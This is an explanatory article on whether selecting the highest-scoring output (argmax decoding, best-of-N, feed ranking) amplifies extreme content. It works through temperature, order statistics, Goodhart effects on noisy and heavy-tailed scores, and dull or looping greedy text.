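# Does selecting the highest-scoring output amplify extreme content?

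## What are highest-score selection and extreme content?

In highest-score selection, a computer system gives each of a set of possible outputs a numerical score and shows the one with the highest score. Language models can use this rule to write text, some chatbots use it to pick their replies, and most social media feeds use a version of it to decide which post goes on top. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, much of the concern about feeds is that they expose people to extremist or radicalising material. Language models attract nearly the opposite complaint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "repetitive, generic text" among the drawbacks of always choosing the most likely next word.

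Both complaints can be right, because such a system has a selection rule and a score that the rule uses, and changing either can change what people see.

### Pool, score and rule

The candidate pool is the set of outputs the system chooses from. The score is the number it gives each candidate, and the system uses the selection rule to choose a candidate based on the scores.

When a language model writes, the pool is its vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The score is the probability the model assigns to each token as the next one, given the text so far. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats, so a 200-token reply takes 200 selections. Engineers call this decoding.

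Chatbots can also choose among whole replies. A retrieval chatbot keeps a stock of ready-made replies and scores each for how well it fits the conversation. *Building an Efficient and Effective Retrieval-based Dialogue System via Mutual Learning* (2021) describes a system in which a fast model picks a shortlist, a slower model rescores it, and the chatbot returns the highest-scoring reply. Other chatbots score replies by how people are likely to receive them. *An Ensemble Dialogue System for Facts-Based Sentence Generation* (2019) trained its ranking model on Reddit threads, using replies with a vote score above 100 as good examples. The bad examples were unpopular replies from unrelated threads and replies with scrambled words.

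In a feed, the pool consists of posts, and the score is mostly predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, like, reply, share or keep watching. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes ranking, to a first approximation, as sorting the available posts by that prediction. YouTube predicts watch time, while Facebook predicts a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, and X (formerly Twitter) also combines several kinds of interaction.

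### From the maximum to a random draw

Argmax selection always takes the candidate with the highest score. Sampling picks a candidate at random, with chances that may depend on the scores. A setting called temperature connects the two, through a formula known as the softmax. If candidate $i$ has score $s_i$ and the temperature is $\tau$, its chance of selection is

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

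Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the city should close its centre to cars, and the chatbot has five candidate replies. The scores here are invented and represent how typical each reply is.

| Reply | Score | Chance at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "It depends on the city." | 3 | 46.3% | 65.6% | 100% |
| B. "Try it on Sundays first." | 2.5 | 28.1% | 24.1% | 0% |
| C. "Yes, the air would be cleaner." | 2 | 17.0% | 8.9% | 0% |
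| D. "Only idiots drive into town." | 1 | 6.3% | 1.2% | 0% |
| E. "Outlaw private cars everywhere." | 0 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0% |

At temperature 1, reply A contributes exp(3), about 20.1, to a total of 43.4, which gives it a 46.3% chance of being chosen. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential, so A contributes 403.4 of 614.8, or 65.6%. At a given temperature, the relative chances of two replies depend only on the gap between their scores. A leads B by half a point, so A is exp(0.5/τ) times as likely as B: 1.6 times at temperature 1, 2.7 times at 0.5, and 148 times at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, A's chance approaches 100%. The formula is undefined at zero because it would divide by zero, so by convention temperature zero means argmax selection. At very high temperatures, the chance of each of the five replies approaches 20%.

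*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) derives the softmax from a trade-off between score and entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. The softmax probabilities maximise the average score plus τ times the entropy. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one candidate to another gains nothing, so $s_i - \tau \ln q_i$ must be equal for every candidate. Solving for $q_i$ gives the formula above. When τ is zero, the entropy term drops out and all the probability goes to the top-scoring candidate. On this account, sampling is a softened form of maximisation and differs from it by degree.

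In a language model, the scores that enter the formula are usually logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so temperature 1 reproduces the model's own probabilities exactly. Some models don't let developers change the temperature, which leaves no direct way to request argmax selection. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a developer sends. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.1 and allows only the default of 1.

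### Greedy decoding, beam search and truncation

Greedy decoding applies argmax selection one token at a time, so it can miss the most probable text overall, which statisticians call the mode. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "A" 0.4. The most likely second token has probability 0.5 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a two-token text with probability 0.30, but the best two-token text starting with "A" has probability 0.36.

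Finding the true mode would mean searching every possible text. Hewitt's Columbia University lecture notes, *Generation Algorithms*, give the size of that search as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of twenty tokens, that is roughly 10 to the 94th power. Beam search is a compromise that carries several partial texts forward at once, extends each, and keeps those with the highest total log-probability, often with a correction for length because longer texts accumulate lower totals. A beam of two would have found the better text in the example. Beam search works well for translation, where there is something close to a correct output, but *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversational systems have largely abandoned it.

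Common decoding methods fall between greedy decoding and plain sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and samples from them. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.9 to 0.95. Both methods exclude unlikely tokens but still choose randomly among the likely ones. If k is 1, top-k sampling is the same as greedy decoding.

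### Best-of-N and top-K ranking

Best-of-N randomly samples N whole replies and keeps the one with the highest score, a step called argmax selection. The score usually comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict how people will rate or react to an output, though *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that for mathematics and code the score may measure correctness instead.

The last step can be softened too. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the maximum with a softmax draw among the N replies. In the version that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses, a parameter controls how the draw treats high scores. One extreme gives ordinary best-of-N, the middle gives a uniform draw, which is equivalent to asking the model once, and the other extreme gives worst-of-N. The right setting depends on how good the score is. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*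 (2025) found, in a mathematical model of the process, that a very low temperature, which strongly favours the highest scores, can magnify the difference between what the reward model measures and what it should measure, while a very high one makes little use of the reward model.

Feeds use top-K ranking, which shows the K highest-scoring posts in order. Unlike top-k sampling, it doesn't then choose among them at random. Ranking affects which posts users see, as well as the order, because users don't read everything in the pool. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw 30% of the posts in their feeds, so low-ranked posts often went unseen.

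### Senses of "extreme"

In statistics, the largest value in a sample is called an extreme value. Argmax selection, which picks the highest-scoring output, therefore always picks an output with an extreme score, but the content doesn't have to be extreme and could be the most polite reply in the pool.

"Extreme" can also mean rare. When a language model's candidates are scored by probability, this is nearly the opposite of the statistical sense, because the top candidate is the most common one. Reply A has the top score in the table because it is so ordinary. Under best-of-N, the top reply can be unusual, because the reward model scores something other than how often the model would write it.

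The remaining senses of "extreme" describe content. Toxic content is insulting, abusive or otherwise harmful to a conversation, and platforms use the word for posts that may not break any explicit rule. Provocative content tends to set off a strong reaction, often anger. Content can also be extreme because it is far from the political centre. These properties overlap but are not the same. Reply D is an insult with hardly any policy in it. Reply E politely proposes a radical policy, so a toxicity filter would probably let it through.

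Studies of feeds need measurable definitions of these terms. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) place news items on a five-point scale from extreme left (−2) to extreme right (+2) and define extremism as the average distance from zero of the items that people click. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) have readers rate tweets on a similar scale, from far left to far right. They define partisanship as the distance from zero, and ask separately about anger and about hostility towards the other political side.

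Very different feeds can have the same average distance of this kind. A feed made up entirely of moderately left-wing items has an average distance of 1, and so does a feed that is half centrist and half far right. A rise in the average may therefore mean more extreme items, or only fewer centrist ones.

### When a high score means extreme content

The same five replies could instead be scored by how many people are predicted to answer back. The insult D might then get 3, the radical proposal E 2.5, and B 1, while C stays at 2 and the noncommittal A gets 0. These are the same numbers as before in a different order, so the chances are also the same but belong to different replies. The next table gives the combined chance of D and E under each score.

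| Score | Uniform random draw | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Argmax selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How typical the reply is | 40% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Predicted number of answers | 40% | 74% | 90% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature moves the share of insults below 40% in the first row and above 40% in the second. Someone who saw only one row might recommend selecting the highest-scoring output to reduce insults, or blame it for causing them, depending on the row.

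Whether selection raises or lowers the share of extreme content depends on how score and content are related within the pool. If people reply to insults more than to sensible suggestions, a score that predicts replies will favour insults. A score unrelated to tone, such as word count, would pick a winner that is extreme in length but, on average, no ruder than a random pick. How much the share changes also depends on the size of the pool and the strength of the relationship.

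A selection rule can only choose from the posts in its pool, so it cannot select an insult that the pool does not contain. Scoring every post for every user would take too much computation on large platforms, so a less demanding process first selects the candidates. The criteria used in that step can strongly affect what the user sees.

### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification means that a kind of content makes up a larger share of what a system shows than of a stated baseline. One common measure divides the first share by the second, so a value above one means amplification. This ratio depends heavily on the baseline. With the score that predicts answers, argmax selection shows reply D every time. That is fivefold amplification compared with a uniform draw, which would show D 20% of the time, and about twofold compared with sampling at temperature 1, which shows it 46% of the time.

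The most direct baseline is the pool average, which is the share of extreme content among all the candidates. A uniform random draw gives the same figure over many repetitions, and *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) uses such a draw as its default for feeds. For language models, picking uniformly from the vocabulary would produce gibberish, so the sensible baseline is a draw from the model's own probabilities at temperature 1.

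For feeds, researchers mostly use a chronological baseline, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Milli and colleagues compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts they followed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) had automated accounts browse both the ranked and the chronological feed on X. An advantage of this baseline is that people can choose it on some platforms, but it is not neutral. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) point out in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* that it favours accounts that post often and offers no defence against spam.

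Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can also conceal earlier amplification. *The Myth of the Algorithm* simulates 100 accounts whose interests all come from the same distribution. The ranking algorithm gives some of them an undeserved boost for fifty rounds, during which users follow some of the accounts they see. If the ranked feed is then compared with a chronological feed, a small continuing boost looks like *de*-amplification. The favoured accounts have already gained extra followers, so they also appear more often in the chronological feed, and the comparison subtracts that advantage.

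Other baselines have their own oddities. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared recommendations with each user's history. On a fan fiction site where sensitive material is common, random recommendations amplified it more than personalised ones did. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used the early part of each test account's feed, before personalisation took hold, as its baseline. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) simulated users and compared their consumption with what it would be without a recommender. Users who blindly followed recommendations drifted to niche content, but when users chose by their own preferences, they consumed less extreme material than in the baseline.

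In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) conclude that no baseline is universally correct. They ask researchers to name their baseline and to hold user behaviour constant when comparing algorithms. That is sound advice, but switching between a chronological feed and a ranked one still changes the score, the order and the pool of posts all at once, since only the ranked feed can include posts from accounts the user does not follow. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of how the ranked feed as a whole affects what a user reads, but a much weaker measure of the effect of selecting the highest score.

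## When does taking the maximum favour extreme items?

In theory, it is easy to hold the pool and the score fixed and change only the selection rule. Statisticians did most of the necessary work in the 1970s for other reasons. Scaria (2003), in *Concomitants of Order Statistics from Morgenstern Family*, gives two typical uses of this work. A breeder chooses rams by their genetic make-up and wants to predict the wool of their offspring. An examiner passes the candidates with the highest marks on a screening test and wants to predict their marks on a later one. Both select on one measurement and want to predict another, called the concomitant. For a feed or a chatbot, the first measurement is the score and the concomitant is how extreme the content is.

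### The correlation formula

Measure both score and extremity in standard deviations from the pool's average. Suppose that they are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that average extremity changes in a straight line as the score rises. If their correlation is $r$, a candidate with score $s_i$ has extremity

$$e_i = r s_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of extremity that the score does not predict. It is independent of the score and averages zero. Argmax selection uses nothing but the score, so the winner's $\varepsilon$ also averages zero, and only the first term is left:

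$$\text{average extremity of the top scorer} = r \times m_N$$

Here $m_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It measures the selection pressure of argmax in standard deviations. David and Galambos published this result in 1974. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (Pham, 2020) uses it to speed up the search for a recommender system's top-scoring item.

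To find $m_N$, note that all $N$ draws fall below $z$ with probability $\Phi(z)^N$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $\varphi$ its density. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and its mean is an integral that *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) evaluates numerically:

$$m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, N \, \Phi(z)^{N-1} \varphi(z) \, dz$$

The table shows the formula's results for weak correlations. Its last two columns give the chance that the highest-scoring item is among the most extreme 5% of the pool.

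| Pool size N | $m_N$ | Shift in extremity at r = 0.2 | Chance at r = 0.2 | Chance at r = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 7.3% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 8.8% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 12.3% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 15.5% | 1.0% |

A correlation of 0.2 means that the score accounts for only 4% of the variation in extremity, but taking the best of 100 still more than doubles the share of very extreme items. The increase is proportionally larger for more extreme items. The most extreme 1% of the pool makes up 3.2% of the top scorers, and the most extreme 0.1% makes up 0.42%. Hardly anyone would notice this by looking at a few winners, because their extremity varies almost as much as the pool's. About 36% of the time, the top scorer of 100 is less extreme than a random item from the same pool.

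If r is zero, the shift is zero for any pool size. If r is negative, picking the highest-scoring output gives a less extreme result than a random draw, and a larger pool makes it even less extreme.

Selection pressure grows slowly with pool size. *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* (苏剑林, 2025) proves that $m_N$, the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, never exceeds $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. For any positive $t$, $\exp(t m_N)$ is at most the average of $\exp(t \times \text{maximum})$, which is at most the sum of the $N$ separate averages, $N\exp(t^2/2)$. Taking logarithms gives $m_N \le \ln N / t + t/2$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$. The bound is somewhat loose (4.08 for 4,096 draws, against 3.63 in simulation), but it grows with $N$ much as $m_N$ does. Doubling a pool of 100 raises the selection pressure by about a tenth, while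 doubling the correlation doubles the effect.

Feeds show many posts, so the average over the top K posts is often more relevant than the top post alone. The same reasoning applies, with the average score of those K posts in place of $m_N$. The top 10 of 1,000 posts have an average score of about 2.65, which at r = 0.2 gives a shift of 0.53, compared with 0.65 for the top post.

Real scores are rarely normally distributed, but Khaledi and Kochar (2000) prove in *Stochastic Comparisons and Dependence among Concomitants of Order Statistics* that the direction of the effect doesn't depend on normality. If average extremity rises with the score throughout its range, higher-ranked items are on average at least as extreme as lower-ranked ones, and if it falls, the order reverses. The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect, and it covers only a single selection from a fixed pool, not changes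 in the pool as users and authors respond to what they see.

### Softmax sampling and its limit

Softmax sampling weights each candidate by $\exp(bs)$, where $b$ is the standard deviation of the raw scores divided by the temperature. In a large pool with normally distributed scores, this weighting turns the bell curve $\exp(-s^2/2)$ into $\exp(-(s-b)^2/2)$, up to a constant, which is the same curve moved up by $b$. The selection pressure is therefore $b$, and the shift in extremity is $r \times b$.

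At b = 1 and r = 0.2, softmax sampling makes the output 0.2 standard deviations more extreme, whether the pool holds a thousand items or a million. Argmax selection makes it 0.65 standard deviations more extreme with a thousand items and 0.97 with a million. Adding candidates therefore increases selection pressure under argmax but barely changes it under softmax sampling.

Sampling can select only scores that are in its finite pool, so its selection pressure can't keep rising with $b$. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) finds that imitating a new distribution by reweighting draws from an old one takes roughly $\exp(D)$ draws. Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of new probability over old. For a bell curve moved by $b$, $D$ is $b^2/2$. A pool of $N$ candidates is therefore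 large enough until $b$ reaches about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which is 2.1 for 10 candidates, 3.0 for 100 and 3.7 for 1,000.

Beyond that point, a few top candidates hold nearly all the probability, and sampling behaves much like argmax selection. Physicists call this condensation. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) applies the same threshold to the softmax that language models use internally to weight earlier tokens. In small pools the change is gradual, but the threshold is still a useful warning that sampling can be close to argmax selection.

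*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a guarantee that doesn't require normally distributed scores. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a temperature of at least $1/\ln(1 + 4N\epsilon)$ keeps the output distribution within a divergence of $\epsilon$ from the one softmax weighting would give with unlimited candidates. For 100 candidates and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, this minimum is 0.27. The guarantee doesn't apply at lower temperatures, and ordinary best-of-N, where the temperature is zero, has no such guarantee.

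### Unequal spread without a difference in averages

The straight-line assumption leaves out a case that matters for social media. *General Distribution Theory of the Concomitants of Order Statistics* (Yang, 1977) covers any joint distribution of score and extremity. Let $g(s)$ be the average extremity of candidates with score $s$. The average extremity of the top scorer is then the average of $g$ at the maximum score. Middling scores are irrelevant to this average but dominate the overall correlation, which can therefore be misleading.

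Suppose 95% of posts are ordinary, and their scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 5% are provocative, and their scores also have mean 0 but have standard deviation 1.5. Provocative posts might behave like this if many get little attention and a few spread widely. The correlation between being provocative and score is zero.

An ordinary post has a 0.135% chance of scoring above 3. A provocative post has a 2.275% chance, because 3 is only two standard deviations above the average for provocative posts. Since 95% of posts are ordinary and 5% are provocative, 0.128% of all posts are ordinary ones that score above 3, and 0.114% are provocative ones that do. Provocative posts therefore make up 47% of the posts above 3.

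| Posts scoring above | Provocative share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 86% |

With these numbers, argmax selection picks a provocative post about 24% of the time from a pool of 100 and about 55% of the time from a pool of 1,000. Softmax sampling from a large pool picks one 9% of the time at b = 1 and 39% of the time at b = 2. An analyst who compared the average scores of the two groups would find no difference and might conclude that the ranking was neutral.

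Provocative posts also make up 47% of posts scoring below −3, so they are as common among the lowest-scoring posts, which nobody sees, as among the highest-scoring ones. If their scores varied less than those of ordinary posts, they would almost vanish from the top. With a standard deviation of 0.8, they would make up only 0.3% of posts above 3. The results are also sensitive to the invented standard deviation of 1.5. With 1.2, the shares above 3 and 4 fall to 19% and 42%.

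### Political positions and the shape of the score

A political scale has two extreme ends, while a scale from polite to toxic has one. Suppose posts' political positions $p$ are normally distributed around the centre with standard deviation 1, and measure extremity as distance from the centre, as D'Ignazi et al. and Milli et al. do. The average distance in the pool is then 0.80.

The table compares scores that rise towards one end, scores that rise towards both ends, and scores that peak at the user's own position $u$. The sampling columns use softmax weights of $\exp(p)$, $\exp(p^2/4)$ and $\exp(-(p-u)^2/2)$, respectively. These weights keep the distribution bell-shaped and change only its centre or width.

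| Score | Average position, sampling | Average distance, sampling | Average distance, argmax from 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises towards one end | 1.0 | 1.17 | 3.2 |
| Rises towards both ends | 0 | 1.13 | 3.4 |
| Peaks at a user at 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.0 |
| Peaks at a user at 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Peaks at a user at 2 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 2.0 |

When the score rises towards both ends, the feed becomes more extreme but its average position doesn't move. An audit that checked only for left or right bias would miss the change. The score has zero correlation with position but a positive correlation with distance from the centre, so whether the correlation formula predicts the change depends on how extremity is measured.

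A score that peaks at the user's own position is a simple model of personalisation. It makes a centrist's feed more moderate than the pool and a far-right user's feed more extreme. For a user at 1, the selection rule determines whether the feed is more moderate or more extreme than the pool. Sampling gives an average distance from the centre of 0.70, below the pool's 0.80, because most posts are near the centre and some of them are still selected. Argmax selection picks a post almost exactly at 1, which is farther from the centre than the pool's average.

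If users are spread out in the same way as posts, argmax matching leaves the average distance across all users at 0.80, so there is no amplification on average. But users far from the centre see almost only posts from their own end.

### Noisy scores

The score a system ranks by is usually an estimate of something else, such as whether a user will reply. Taking the maximum favours items whose estimates are too high.

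Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the highest estimate tends to be too high even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average. This overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the paper gives an average overestimate of 0.54 when neighbouring options differ by 1 and 0.07 when they differ by 3. The original figures were 0.22 and 0.00, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly than they first reported.

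The same effect goes by the name of regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is drafting basketball players by height alone: height goes with ability, but imperfectly, so the tallest player is probably not as good as the height suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) models it as a score equal to the true value plus independent noise. If both are normal with mean zero, then

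$$\text{expected true value} = \frac{\text{variance of true value}}{\text{variance of true value} + \text{variance of noise}} \times \text{score}$$

When true quality and noise have equal variances, half of the winner's apparent advantage is noise. In this model, more selection still raises true quality, but by less than it raises the score. Experiments with reward models have found true quality falling as the score rises, so some other mechanism must also be involved there.

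Noise in predicted engagement weakens amplification if it is unrelated to extremity. If actual engagement has a correlation of 0.2 with extremity and the prediction has equal parts signal and noise, the prediction's correlation with extremity is only 0.14. A poor engagement predictor would then amplify provocative posts less than a good one.

But a predictor might well make larger errors on fringe or provocative posts if it has seen fewer of them. Suppose all posts are in fact equally engaging, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary posts and 1.5 for provocative ones. These are the numbers from the unequal-spread example, so provocative posts would make up 86% of those scoring above 4, even though users find them no more engaging than other posts.

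The usual remedy is a Bayesian correction that pulls every estimate towards the average, and pulls unreliable ones harder. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that Smith and Winkler recommended this approach. If all the errors are the same size, the correction moves every score towards the average by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same and argmax selection picks the same post. The correction can change the choice only when reliability varies. For example, suppose true values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and errors have a variance of 1 for ordinary posts and 2 for provocative ones. The correction then divides an ordinary post's score by two and a provocative post's by three. An ordinary post at 3 becomes 1.5 and overtakes a provocative post at 4, which becomes 1.33.

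### Heavy-tailed errors

Rare, very large errors mostly determine how badly strong selection can go wrong. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as the true value plus an independent error, keeps only items whose score exceeds a threshold, and raises that threshold without limit. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper bound, the average true value of the remaining items also rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average true value of the remaining items returns to that of the whole pool, because a very high score then almost always comes from an enormous error.

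A rough example shows how this can look in a finite pool. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution and scores have no error, except that one post in 1,000 has an error between 10 and 100, perhaps because bots inflated its count. The top scorer's average true value is 1.5 in a pool of 10 and 2.3 in a pool of 100. It drops to 1.2 in a pool of 1,000, because there is a 63% chance that an inflated post is present and wins. In a pool of 5,000, it is below 0.1.

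Whether taking the maximum favours extreme items depends on whether extremity correlates with an item's true value or with the error in its score. If it correlates only with the true value and the errors are heavy-tailed, the winners' average extremity eventually returns to the pool's average as selection gets stronger. If it correlates with the error, for instance because bots promote partisan posts, very strong selection favours extreme content even though users don't.

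El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, where it harms the goal. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. The weakest point of the theorems of Kwa and colleagues, as they acknowledge, is the assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of the quality of the reply, which is probably false. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory without this assumption.

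Kwa and colleagues examined whether real scores are heavy-tailed, using two reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were close to normally distributed, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The near-normal scores are mildly reassuring for best-of-N, although both models are small by current standards and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed.

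Raw engagement counts are more worrying, since one viral post can collect more shares than thousands of others combined. A score with a fixed upper limit, such as the predicted probability of a click, rules out the catastrophic case but not ordinary overestimates or unequal spread.

### How far best-of-N can move the output

For best-of-N there is also a limit that holds whatever the score rewards. Sort a model's possible replies by score and let $u$ be a reply's percentile, from 0 to 1. For a single random reply, $u$ is uniform. For the best of $N$, its density is $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence between the two is the average of $\ln N + (N-1)\ln u$ over the winners, and since $\ln u$ averages $-1/N$ for them, it comes to

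$$D = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Many papers treated the formula $\ln N - (N-1)/N$ as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N from the original model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely replies, one better than the other. Best-of-N picks the better one with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$, so the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while the formula gives 3.62 at N = 100. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same reply twice, which is normal for long replies.

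The table below gives the bound in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The third column gives the divergence at which softmax weighting reaches the same average score, if scores are normally distributed. The last column gives the largest share of best-of-N outputs that could contain a kind of content found in 1% of the model's replies.

| N | Bound on divergence | Softmax with the same average score | Largest possible share |
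|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.14 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 5.25 | over 99.9% |

Softmax weighting departs as little as possible from the model's own distribution for a given average score. Its departure is modestly smaller, by 11 to 17%, than when taking the maximum gives the same average score.

A bound on divergence can also limit how far averages move. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses inequalities of this type. If a trait is normally distributed in the pool, a divergence of $D$ can shift its average by at most $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations, however the trait relates to the score. This limit is 1.13 for best-of-4 and 2.69 for best-of-100. Kwa and colleagues prove that no such limit exists for a heavy-tailed trait. Its average can rise by any amount while the divergence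 stays close to zero, because a tiny increase in the frequency of enormous values is enough. A low divergence is therefore poor evidence that very extreme outputs have stayed rare.

The last column of the table doesn't depend on any assumption about tails. If 1% of a chatbot's drafts contain an insult, the chance that at least one of N drafts does is $1 - 0.99^N$. A chatbot that picks the highest-scoring of four drafts can't insult people more than about 3.9% of the time, even if its reward model scores insults above everything else. A feed that ranks a thousand posts has no comparable limit.

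## Does choosing the most probable text make it more toxic?

When the score is the model's own probability, choosing the highest-scoring text usually makes the output duller. It also tends to make the output slightly less toxic after an ordinary prompt, but can make it more toxic after a hostile one. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of tutoring systems, states the common view that low temperatures produce "safer and more predictable outputs". There is strong evidence that the outputs are more predictable, but whether they are safer depends on what the model was already likely to write.

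### Dull replies

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a chatbot on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles. When they asked it "How old are you?", the top-ranked reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 per token. "Twenty-five" ranked much lower, at −1.64. "I don't know" also ranked first when they asked the chatbot what it was doing and what its name was.

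The phrase is common in film dialogue, appearing in 0.45% of the training sentences, but few people use it to answer a question about their age. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that dull replies use similar words, while interesting replies differ from one another. Suppose 10% of people dodge the question with the same three words and the other 90% give their age, spread evenly over 60 ages. Each age then has a probability of 1.5%, so the dodge is the most probable reply even though 90% of people answer the question.

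Li and colleagues fixed much of this by changing the score. They subtracted a multiple of the reply's general log-probability, so replies that would be likely after any message lost points:

$$\text{score} = \log p(\text{reply} \mid \text{message}) - \lambda \log p(\text{reply})$$

On film dialogue, the number of distinct word pairs per generated word rose from 0.014 to 0.066. The system still searched for the highest-scoring reply, so the dullness had come largely from how it scored replies.

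### Loops and empty texts

In longer texts, maximising probability produces loops. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue 5,000 web passages for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a text as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The last column gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step.

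| Method | Texts ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 texts | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Each time a phrase repeats, it becomes more likely to repeat again, so greedy decoding rarely gets out of a loop. Human writers keep moving to less predictable words, which Holtzman and colleagues suggest may be because people avoid stating the obvious. Plain sampling, by contrast, picks so many unlikely words that the text stops making sense. One sample described a mass migration of an animal called the "umidauda".

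Loops are mainly a problem in open-ended writing. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) found them in 96% to 98% of stories written with greedy decoding, but in fewer than 1% of texts in every other task tested, including dialogue. Human raters preferred greedy chatbot replies to those produced by plain sampling. A chatbot that answers in a sentence or two may therefore be dull without looping.

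Greedy decoding and beam search only approximate the most probable text, which can be worse than the text they find. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a model's most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so their program could drop any partial translation once it became less probable than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

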